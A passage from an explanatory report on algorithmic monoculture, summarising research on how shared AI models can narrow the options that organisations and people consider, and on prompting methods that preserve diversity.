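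The bound doesn't carry over easily to value-laden decisions. It assumes that a candidate is worth the same to every employer, whereas a park may be worth a lot to one town and little to another. It also assumes that advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the bound weakens as advice becomes more biased, and disappears if the bias is severe enough. For a town that cares most about its disabled residents, a model that neglects them might well put pairs of options in the wrong order more often than the right one.

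### Rejected everywhere

Monoculture can also harm the people whom organisations judge. If every employer screens applications with the same software, someone it rates badly may get no interviews at all. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with the ratio

$$H = \frac{P(\text{every decision-maker fails the person})}{\prod_i P(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails the person})}$$

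The ratio is the share of applicants whom every employer rejects, divided by the share they would all reject if their decisions were unrelated. If two employers each reject half of applicants independently, they both reject a quarter, and the ratio is 1. If they reject the same half, the ratio is 2.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data causes models to fail the same people. They trained sets of simple models on German credit records and US census data to predict outcomes such as whether somebody had health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records of the same kind. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

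Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared base failed together less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The result also depended on how they adapted the base model to each task. Two councils that use the same underlying model through different tools therefore won't necessarily overlook the same things.

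The ratio can also be calculated for overlooked options. Suppose each of ten councils has an 80% chance of overlooking an adult day centre as a use for an empty school. If they overlook it independently, all ten will miss it about 11% of the time. If they all rely on one list, all ten will miss it 80% of the time, which is about 7.5 times as often.

### The case for the defence

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), written by a philosopher and one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result, argues that the usual objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive.

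They reply to the worry about exclusion by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The candidate ranked second on a shared list can still be hired by the second firm, because the first firm has already taken the top candidate. A shared algorithm is also not clearly more likely to shut out a whole social group. It does so only if it ranks the entire group at the bottom, while separate algorithms can leave a group jobless in many ways, even if none of them ranks it last.

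This reply doesn't apply to options. Fifty councils can all choose housing, so an option that comes second on every list may never be chosen. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, where every jury could pick the same actor. They expect competition to help, since nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winner were always the same, but councils don't lose viewers by copying one another. The people who would have used a day centre lose out when it is left off a list, even though the centre itself isn't wronged.

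Another worry is that monoculture affects people's power over their own prospects. It could leave a rejected applicant with nowhere else to try, or make it too easy to game the one algorithm that matters. Hedden and Raghavan think these considerations count both for and against monoculture. For example, separate systems favour people with the time and money to submit many applications, and applicants can also game an algorithm that only one firm uses. The concern about gaming seems stronger when models suggest options than when they screen applicants. A developer who wanted schools turned into flats could try to get arguments for flats onto many of the web pages that models learn from or search, which would reach every council using those models at once.

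Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Separate judgements contain more information than a single judgement of the same quality, so separate algorithms tend to find better candidates. But one algorithm that combined all those judgements could do even better. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they shared an average of their separate estimates, nearly as well when each used its own, and worst when they all used the same single estimate.

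Somebody would still have to collect all the separate judgements, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may be impractical. Consulting a language model is unlikely to replace this step because, although the model learns from a huge number of people's writing, in ideation it tends to return the most common ideas rather than all of them. A joint list of every use that councils and residents had thought of separately would match the shared average in the simulations more closely than the model's output does.

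### Who tries the unpopular option?

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it discourages experiments. They model this as a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. If everyone sees the same results and plays whichever machine has done best so far, an unlucky start can put people off the better machine permanently. If separate groups can't see one another's results, some will probably have better luck with it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better machine.

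Councils could make the same mistake with day centres. If the first two fail because they are badly managed, and a model summarises that record for the other councils, they may all decide against opening one.

Hedden and Raghavan have several replies. Online platforms deliberately show people some less promising results in order to learn about them. A few users who ignore the advice, or want something unusual, may generate enough evidence for everyone. And firms can't all hire the same person, so most have to try somebody lower on the list. But this last reply applies only where one choice prevents another, and an organisation that chooses a policy mostly doesn't prevent others from choosing it too. Where anyone can choose any option, Hedden and Raghavan say their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms.

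In a market simulated for *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, with one set of carriers, agents built on an OpenAI model sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier. That carrier was also the most common first choice of agents built on Anthropic's and Google's models. It then ran out of space and raised its prices, which pushed business towards other carriers, including newcomers with no ratings. Mixing agents from the three developers had no clear effect on concentration, but showing agents how much space each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third.

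Employers can also respond to crowding. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that total welfare can improve greatly when firms use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of simply following it. An employer has a reason to avoid a candidate whom all its rivals are pursuing, but a council that converts a school into homes is no worse off if many other councils do the same. It may even prefer a popular option, since that is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

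### Fifty cities

A shared plan can have a better chance of working than separate plans, but it can also fail everywhere at once. Suppose fifty cities have the same problem, and everyone agrees on what would count as solving it. If they all adopt the plan a model recommends, there is a 0.7 chance that it works in every city and a 0.3 chance that it fails in every city. If each city devises its own plan, each plan has a 0.6 chance of working, independently of the others.

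The shared plan gives more successes on average than separate plans, 35 compared with 30. But there is a 30% chance that it fails in all 50 cities, leaving them no successful plan to copy. With separate plans, the chance that none works is $0.4^{50}$, effectively zero.

This matters if, after a year, every city can see what worked elsewhere and adopt it at no cost. Separate plans would then produce an average of 30 successes in the first year and 50 in the second, for a total of 80. A shared plan would average 35 each year, for a total of 70. If the shared plan failed, the cities could all switch to another one, but it would need at least a two-thirds chance of working to bring the average total up to 80.

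Whether asking the model again would achieve that depends on why its first suggestion failed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a related problem, in which several models that classify people are trained on one dataset and may all fail the same person. If the cause is chance in the training process, training more versions on the same data helps. If the data contained nobody like that person, more versions may not help, and the only general solution is more data. Similarly, asking a language model again may bring up a plan that it rarely suggests, but probably not one that its training text hardly mentions.

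The cities don't need fifty separate plans. If 45 follow the model and five each make their own plan, the average number of successes in the first year is 34.5, only half a success below the maximum. The chance that nothing works falls from 30% to $0.3 \times 0.4^5$, or about 0.3%, and the two-year total rises to about 84. That total is higher than if all the cities followed the model or all made their own plans, and five is the best number of independent cities under these assumptions.

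As with the two employers, the cities probably wouldn't reach the best overall outcome on their own, because each would choose what is best for itself. One city would gain by going its own way, because its plan might still work if the shared one fails. But a second city that did the same would lose 0.1 of a success in the first year and gain only 0.07 in the second, so it would rather wait and copy.

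The example overstates the advantage of separate planning, because real cities hire the same consultants and read the same case studies. If their 50 plans were really copies of five, the chance that none works would be about 1%, still far below 30%. If they were all copies of one plan, separate planning would have no advantage, and the cities might as well use the better plan.

### What if cities disagree about success?

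So far, we have assumed that a plan either works or doesn't. Now suppose 50 cities are planning what to do with empty schools. Most residents put affordable homes first in 30 of the cities and open space first in the other 20. The model recommends housing everywhere, and each housing plan has a 0.7 chance of delivering affordable homes. Without the model, each city pursues what most of its residents want, with a 0.6 chance of delivering it. The table gives the average number of successes in the first year.

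| What counts as success | Shared housing plan | Separate plans |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable homes, in every city | 35 | 18 |
| Whatever most residents of each city put first | 21 | 30 |
| Open space, in every city | 0 | 12 |

The facts are the same in every row, but the shared plan wins by 17 in the first and loses by nine in the second. Someone who believes a housing shortage should come before local wishes has a coherent reason to favour the first row. Evidence about the plans can't settle which row to use, so an official who reports that the shared plan "works better" has already made a value judgement.

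Copying also becomes less useful. Cities can learn from another city's successful park what a park costs and how many people use it, but that success doesn't give a city that wants homes a reason to build a park. The slot-machine theorem has the same limitation, because it assumes that a machine pays everyone equally. When people value different things, there are several best options to find, so a wide search is more important.

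This example makes separate decisions look better than they are, because it assumes that each city does what most of its residents want. Some councils will ignore their residents, whether or not they consult a model. Even when a council follows the majority, the residents who wanted something else don't get it.

### Strategic advice and a tariff formula

There is some evidence that organisations with different problems get the same advice. In a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, researchers described workplace dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and asked them to pick one of two strategies. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations on questions such as whether a firm should prioritise long-term or short-term growth, and whether it should use technology to automate jobs or to help people do them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled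 scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*).

The models' choices usually clustered around the same strategy, whereas the researchers expected them to vary if the models were responding to each firm's circumstances. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Levina, one of the researchers, describes the models as choosing fashionable strategies "almost uniformly", regardless of context.

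This is evidence about steering rather than narrowing, because a forced choice between two strategies can't show which others a model would have suggested. ChatGPT also sometimes rejected the choice and recommended both. The researchers still recommend using models to generate alternatives and find blind spots, which fits the earlier finding that models cover more considerations when asked for a list than when asked for an answer.

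It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much, since good advisers may often agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that models' apparent excess agreement on test questions shrank sharply, and sometimes reversed, when the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. Excess agreement is even harder to judge on questions of strategy, which have no answer key to supply a baseline.

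The tariffs that the White House announced in April 2025 are a well-known example from government. Confino (2025, *Trump’s tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math*) reports that the calculation divided the US trade deficit with each country by that country's exports to the US. If a country sells the US $100bn of goods and buys $60bn, the result is 40%. Roberts (2025, *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*) points out that the published formula also multiplied by two Greek letters, set at 0.25 and 4, which cancel out.

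Users of the social network X noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of this formula when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits. Roberts reports that The Verge, a technology news site, got much the same result in its own test. Crouse (2025), in *Were the White House’s Tariffs Calculations Done By AI?*, also reports that all four chatbots produced the formula.

It is only a guess that officials used a chatbot. People ran these tests after the announcement, when they knew which formula they were looking for, and there are few possible answers to a request for an easy way to even out trade. The case still shows that officials who asked one chatbot that question and checked the answer with three other companies' chatbots could have mistaken the agreement for confirmation. They would also have had to ask a different question to learn about ways to reduce a deficit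 without tariffs, or reasons not to worry about the deficit.

### Is variety worth protecting?

Pluralists have at least three reasons to want variety across organisations. One is that when more plans are in use, somebody is more likely to find a good one. The example of the 50 cities shows how strong this reason can be, but also that a handful of different plans may be enough.

Representation requires more than plans that perform well. If every council's list omits the use that disabled residents would have put first, those residents can't point to any council that considered it. Having five cities experiment doesn't solve this problem unless one of them happens to try the missing use.

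Variety also helps people contest a decision. Residents who object to a housing scheme have a stronger case if a similar town has turned its school into a nursery, because officials can't easily call the idea unrealistic. If every town has chosen housing, officials can cite those choices as independent support, although they may all come from a single model's answer. The objectors would then have to argue for an alternative without an example to cite, probably with less time and money than the council has.

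The lost options may have been bad ones, so a fall in variety isn't always a loss. Some councils, left to themselves, would keep a building empty for years or sell it to a councillor's friend, and residents would be better off if a model's suggestions led to ordinary housing instead. This argument is weaker where people disagree about which options are bad, because whoever compiles the list then settles the disagreement without having to argue for their view. Readers lose some time considering a poor option, but they can't choose a good one that was left off the list.

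The other reply is that consistency is a form of fairness. Hedden and Raghavan note that algorithms can make decisions more consistent, and that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in the interaction of many. Two people with the same disability should not get different benefits because they live on opposite sides of a council boundary, so variety between councils is a fault in such decisions.

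But consistency requires treating like cases alike, and two towns with identical school buildings aren't alike if their residents want different things. It also doesn't require everyone to start from the same ideas. A country can apply the same disability benefit rules everywhere and still want the people who write them to consider many versions. An option they miss affects everyone the rules cover, so the case for a wide search is strongest where the final decision has to be uniform.

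## Does the narrowing last after people stop using AI, and does it build on itself?

If fifty councils all turned their schools into housing on a model's advice, they could still try something else next time, as long as their planners could think of it. In two experiments, people's ideas stayed somewhat more alike after they stopped using AI, but one experiment tested people only a minute later and the other had just 61 participants. According to several theories, narrowing could also build on itself through the text models learn from and the habits people pick up. So far, studies of scientific papers have found clearer changes in wording than in subject matter.

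### Practising with AI, then working alone

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a bottle, with two minutes for each. In three practice rounds, one group worked alone, another saw seven of GPT-4o's ideas for each object, and another saw seven strategies from SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that suggests moves such as substituting or combining parts. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a final round with a new object and no help.

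In that final round, the ideas of people who had practised with strategies were less original than those of people who had never had AI. They were also more alike, both within each person's list and across the group. People who had practised with ready-made ideas showed no clear after-effect. A strategy is easy to reuse on a new object, whereas a use for a shoe is little help in thinking of uses for a bottle. People also seem to have largely ignored the ready-made ideas they saw, since their own scored almost half a point lower for originality on a five-point scale.

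The result for groups is less certain than the one for individuals, because Kumar and colleagues only simulated groups, by drawing seven ideas at random 150 times from the same participants. They also didn't test strategies written by a person, so a printed brainstorming checklist might have the same effect. Still, a planner who gets used to a model's way of breaking down a problem could keep using it long after forgetting the model's suggestions.

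Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, waited longer before retesting people. On the first day, 61 students listed uses for an object without AI. About half then used ChatGPT for similar tasks on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked without it again on days 7 and 30. The table shows the average embedding similarity of each group's ideas, where a higher score means less diversity.

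| When | Never used ChatGPT in the study | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity once they worked alone, but their ideas were still more alike than non-users' ideas a month later. Oddly, this gap in similarity doubled between day 7 and day 30. The day-30 test used only one object, a sponge, which may have produced an unusual result, and some students may have kept using ChatGPT outside the study. The study had too few students to prove that the effect lasts, but it justifies running a larger one.

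Changes in values have also varied in how long they last. The shift towards personal values after discussing a dilemma with a chatbot had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, but the effects of deliberately slanted models on moral judgements were still present two weeks later.

### When models learn from models

Even if people's ideas became as varied as before once they stopped using AI, the narrower text they had already published would remain. Developers may train the next model on that text, and its users may then publish more like it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues that trained each version of a small language model on text written by the previous version. By the ninth generation, the model had undergone what researchers call model collapse, and it answered a prompt about medieval church towers by listing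 jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

Rare material tends to disappear first. If 2% of texts about empty schools mention a day centre, and a model is trained on 100 such texts, there is a 13% chance that none of them mentions one ($0.98^{100}$). Later models trained only on that model's output can't easily recover the idea. Real training sets are far larger, so only very rare ideas are at risk of being lost by chance in this way.

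Preference training could cause faster losses. In the earlier example, it squared the probability of every answer and rescaled the results, raising housing's share of a model's suggestions from 23% to about 63%. Suppose each new model is first trained on a mix of its predecessor's answers and fresh human text in which housing's share is still 23%, then goes through the same preference training.

| Fresh human text in the mixture | Housing's share, first model | Second model | Eventually |
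|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| Half | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 90% | 63% | 72% | 74% |

Fresh human text therefore limits the loop, but only if the people writing it haven't absorbed the model's preferences. The example also assumes that developers never correct the bias. Real models haven't consistently narrowed in this way. In the University of Copenhagen's measurements, most newer models gave a wider range of information than older ones.

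*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) notes that learning from another model's output can improve a model, although repeated rounds push it towards a narrower range. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites research in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

### Cheap knowledge and full knowledge

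Peterson's own simulation models people who rely on a narrowed source. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn traditionally, use AI or not learn at all. Traditional learning draws at random from the whole curve. AI costs less, but it draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle.

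The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their draw brings public knowledge to the truth, so rare knowledge pays well when few people have it. Peterson measures the remaining error with the Hellinger distance between the true curve *p* and the public one *q*,

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int \bigl(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\bigr)^2\,dx}$$

which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional learning. It was 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

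The size of the effect depends heavily on how much AI leaves out. Limiting AI to ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean excludes more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson set the limit at two standard deviations, so that AI missed only very unusual ideas, the effect was minimal. The effect was also smaller when people learned quickly that rare knowledge had become valuable.

In the model, the narrowing builds on itself only because each new generation, arriving every ten rounds, is assumed to take existing public knowledge to be all there is and search within it. Without this turnover, people lose some of the tails once, but the loss doesn't keep growing. A new planner who inherits files in which every closed school became housing could make the same mistake by assuming that earlier planners had considered the alternatives and rejected them.

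Value-laden decisions have no true curve to recover, but the tails could stand for the options that minorities prefer. Peterson compares the payoffs to patents, which reward people for finding something new. A planner who discovers that disabled residents want a day centre usually gets no such reward, so people may have less incentive to return to the neglected options.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) proposes a different mechanism. People who study their own situation also add a little to shared knowledge. For example, a planner who visits a school to decide its future may write a case study that helps other towns. If an AI agent gives her a good enough recommendation, she may skip the visit and never write the case study. In the model, better AI advice can eventually leave people worse off because shared knowledge shrinks.

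*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence for this model. But it objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, and that its result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas or values become and stay dominant while the alternatives fade. It argues that this can happen when people and models learn from each other without realising it. A model learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. The users take this as independent confirmation, become more confident and pass that confidence back to the model.

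In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps receiving new, imperfect evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to miss the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

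The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip from the AI to the users and back. When it is above 1, confidence in the repeated belief grows exponentially while evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push it above 1.

That threshold may be harder to reach than it looks, because the AI could give each person less weight as the number of users grows. If it gave each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves ($\lambda_2$ above 1) for lock-in to occur. The model also leaves out fact-checking and whatever an AI learns independently of its users. Value-laden decisions have no true number to estimate, but people can still count the same opinion twice. For example, a council might take an AI's preference for housing as independent support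 when the AI learned it from councils like that one.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. The simulated people held views taken from Reddit debates and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had access to everyone's opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

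The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, the diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They also tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of either model, and it turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that diversity fell after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

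Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. A new version of a chatbot may change what people use it for, even if that version has learned nothing from its users. The measure also tracks the topics people write about and doesn't capture which side they take.

### Have scientific papers become more alike?

Scientific papers are a useful place to look for narrowing because many researchers write with AI, and decades of older papers are available for comparison. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore", and 199 became less frequent, including "good". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. But the overall variety of words showed no clear break in 2022.

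Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* that vocabulary had become more varied in papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but returned to their historical level in 2026. A broader analysis of more than 880,000 texts, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that language models made writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. By contrast, the college essays written after ChatGPT's release used more varied words but contained more similar ideas.

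Changes in subject matter are harder to attribute to AI. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the range of topics barely changed in physics and mathematics. It narrowed in computer science, but that trend began well before 2022, as researchers converged on areas such as deep learning. In health and life sciences, an apparent narrowing after 2022 came largely from standard passages about licences and authors' roles, and most of it disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases.

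In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found stronger signs of convergence in more than 26,000 papers from eight fields. They compared each paper with a fixed number of papers from the previous five years, so the growth of the literature couldn't by itself produce more matches. The share of text that closely resembled recent work rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The number of pairs of passages making essentially the same scientific point also rose, from 155 in 2015–2020 to 459 in 2021–2025.

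These results are compatible with the nearly flat topic measures. Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the differences between randomly chosen papers, and that average would barely change if another 1% of each paper's text resembled earlier work. The rise that Doron-Arad and Mossel found also began in 2021, so AI can't have started it, though it may have accelerated it.

Some groups of researchers may be converging more than others. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 13,847 articles and found that after 2022, abstracts by first authors working in countries where English isn't the dominant language became less novel relative to those from English-speaking countries. But abstracts can sound more alike even when the research differs. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) notes that AI-assisted papers stay closer to the centre of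 their topics but may still contain new methods or results.

All this evidence concerns wording and subject matter, which are poor indicators of the positions people take. For example, reports on ten different subjects could all put cost ahead of community.

### Why culture may resist

People reject some of what a model gives them. Kumar and colleagues' participants mostly passed over its ready-made ideas. The decline in the use of "delve" may also be partly due to writers avoiding a word that had come to sound machine-made, although developers updated their models too. But ideas are harder to avoid than words, because a planner can recognise the phrases a chatbot overuses without knowing that thousands of other people have received the same suggestion.

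Narrower knowledge within each field could also help people combine ideas from different fields. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that AI turns specialised knowledge into consistent pieces that are easier to fit together, provided people use it actively. People also narrowed one another's ideas before AI existed. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, ideas converged along chains of people but stayed more varied when many of the suggestions came from ChatGPT.

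Research on cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and customs spread and change, gives a more general reason to expect resilience. Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, argues that people change ideas to fit their own ways of thinking as they pass them on. Acerbi and De Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, show that even weak individual preferences can determine where a culture settles when people also influence one another.

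A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose planners choose between housing and a day centre, and 20% of them prefer a day centre. Each year, 95% copy the previous year's mix of choices and 5% follow their own preference. If $x_t$ is the share who choose a day centre in year *t*, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + 0.05 \times 0.2$$

Even if nobody chooses a day centre at first, the share of people who do eventually reaches 20%, because copying preserves the existing mix while preferences keep moving it toward that level. Recovery is slow, taking about 14 years to get halfway.

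Suppose the 95% consult a model that exaggerates whatever is already common, squaring the two shares and rescaling them as in the training example. The share of day centres then settles at about 1%, even if it starts at 20%. A preference that would win when people copy one another faithfully can therefore lose when they copy one another through such a model. The 5% would also need to know that day centres are an option, but they might learn this from residents or another town even if the model never suggested one.

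## Which ways of using AI keep the range of options wide?

The best-supported remedy is for people to think of their own options before a model suggests any, although most of the evidence comes from creative tasks. Giving the model varied and relevant starting points also helps. Using models from several companies adds less variety than you might expect, at least for generating ideas.

### Who comes up with the idea?

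In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for bad experiences, such as their most boring class or the messiest room they had lived in, and to briefly explain each one. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages between them.

Dong and Yakura compared three groups of people writing metaphors, and preregistered the comparison by committing to it before collecting data. One group worked without AI. Another saw five of GPT-4o's metaphors, with explanations, before writing. The third had to think of a metaphor first and then saw five explanations of it by GPT-4o. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so a lower score means a more diverse pool.

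| Role of AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Refined people's own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The pools became more alike when the model supplied ideas, but not clearly so when it only refined them. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', and they remained so when the model only refined ideas. This difference was no longer detectable when the model supplied ideas, though the results don't confirm that AI ideas reduced it.

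But when Dong and Yakura scored each metaphor together with its explanation, the refinement group's responses were also more alike than those of the group without AI. They think the model gave people's writing a common style. That could be a bigger problem in policy, where a proposal's explanation contains the considerations behind it. Ten officers might propose ten different uses for a school, but if they use a model to write the explanations, all ten might be justified by cost and community benefit.

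In the AI groups, 84 of 228 non-native speakers worked in their own language and had the model translate the result. Their metaphors had a similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers. The overall trend was statistically significant, but the gap between the two non-native groups is tiny, and participants chose which language to use. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' English answers also became more varied when the models first reasoned in several languages. A council could cheaply invite residents to write suggestions in their own language and translate them afterwards.

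People may still prefer to start with the model's ideas, because this earned higher ratings. Another 351 people scored the metaphors out of 100 without knowing which writers had used AI. Starting with AI ideas raised scores for aptness and explanation by three to four points, and native speakers also gained almost five points for novelty and surprise. Using AI for refinement raised native speakers' scores by about three points on each measure, but brought no clear gain for non-native speakers. Non-native speakers, whose ideas added the most variety, therefore had the least reason to choose refinement, even though it preserved that variety.

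Delaying the use of a model may also help. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared writers who used one from the start with writers who first thought of ideas alone. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the model's (0.65 compared with 0.90), but they were not significantly more diverse from writer to writer.

### Varied starting points

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with more varied suggestions. They had a model invent ten personas with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, then write 30 plots as each persona. One plot, written as Carlos, a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, was about a floating hotel that drifts off into space. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots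 from one of the original prompts.

Wan and Kalman analysed stories by 97 people. People who could see one of these plots, or up to five, wrote stories that were no more alike than those of people working alone. The similarity scores were 90.1 with one plot, 90.2 with up to five and 90.6 with none.

The sample was small, and the study had only a 55% chance of detecting differences of the size it observed. Even so, a loss of diversity as large as Doshi and Hauser's is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one AI idea on similarity runs from roughly −1.4 to 0.4 points, well below their 0.87. No group received the newer model's plots without personas, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the personas.

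Terwiesch and colleagues tested more ways of varying the input in a task where GPT-4o invented products for students. They measured diversity as the average distance between ideas.

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
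| Random constraints, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope | 0.735 |
| Short drafts, which the model revised to be more varied | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in each prompt | 0.686 |
| A plain request for many ideas | 0.679 |
| Making each idea "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| One idea from each of many separate chats | 0.452 |

The sonnets barely helped, so the variation probably has to be relevant to the task. Asking for bolder ideas backfired, partly because the model kept adding scents to the products. Separate chats did worst, perhaps because the model had no record of its earlier suggestions. Planners in an office who each open a new chat and ask for one idea would face much the same problem.

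Starting from problems that students had identified made the model's solutions more varied, which is a reason for people to define the problem themselves. However, the researchers, not the students, worked with the model. They gave it the students' existing ideas and asked for other ways to meet the same needs.

Generating more ideas also helped somewhat. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. A very long list may therefore still miss an unusual option, and reading it takes time.

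Deng and colleagues found that giving a model random, ordinary personas worked better than giving it the personas of famous innovators. In their fitness-product task, sessions with ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, covered 208 combinations of categories, the same number as people did. Sessions with the personas of fitness entrepreneurs covered 164.

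With ordinary personas, however, each session stayed closer to its first idea. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the model to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then describe the ideas in full. With both methods together, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, 22% more than 83 people working normally. People who followed a similar procedure didn't improve, perhaps because it is hard to abandon a line of thought on request.

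### When personas fall short

Dong and Yakura got a much worse result from personas. They built one for each writer in their experiment, using details such as age, education, income, politics and first language, then had three models write the metaphors as those personas. In the main comparison, the model with the most diverse metaphors, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75.3% of the diversity of people without AI. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one from people who had seen AI ideas.

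Having the personas of non-native speakers write in their own languages helped but didn't close the gap. Raising the temperature also helped, until the models reached a limit. Only GPT-4o mini got past that limit, and when it did, about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

Part of the explanation is that these personas replaced people. Wan and Kalman used personas only to vary the suggestions, and people with their own ideas still wrote the stories. But that can't be the whole explanation, because personas also worked well when models generated product ideas without people involved.

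The details in the personas probably matter as well. A night-shift nurse has needs that can prompt product ideas, whereas it is hard to infer from somebody's age and income what their messiest room felt like. This fits Deng and colleagues' view that a persona is useful if it starts a session at a point that other sessions don't reach. Nobody has compared the two kinds of persona on the same task, so this is only a likely explanation.

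If a council is using AI to find uses for an empty school, "a resident who can't drive and looks after her disabled husband" is likely to be a better prompt than "a woman of 70". Dynamic Moral Profiling similarly starts each query from different values. A council can use either kind of prompt to find options, but not to learn what residents want.

### Questions instead of rewrites

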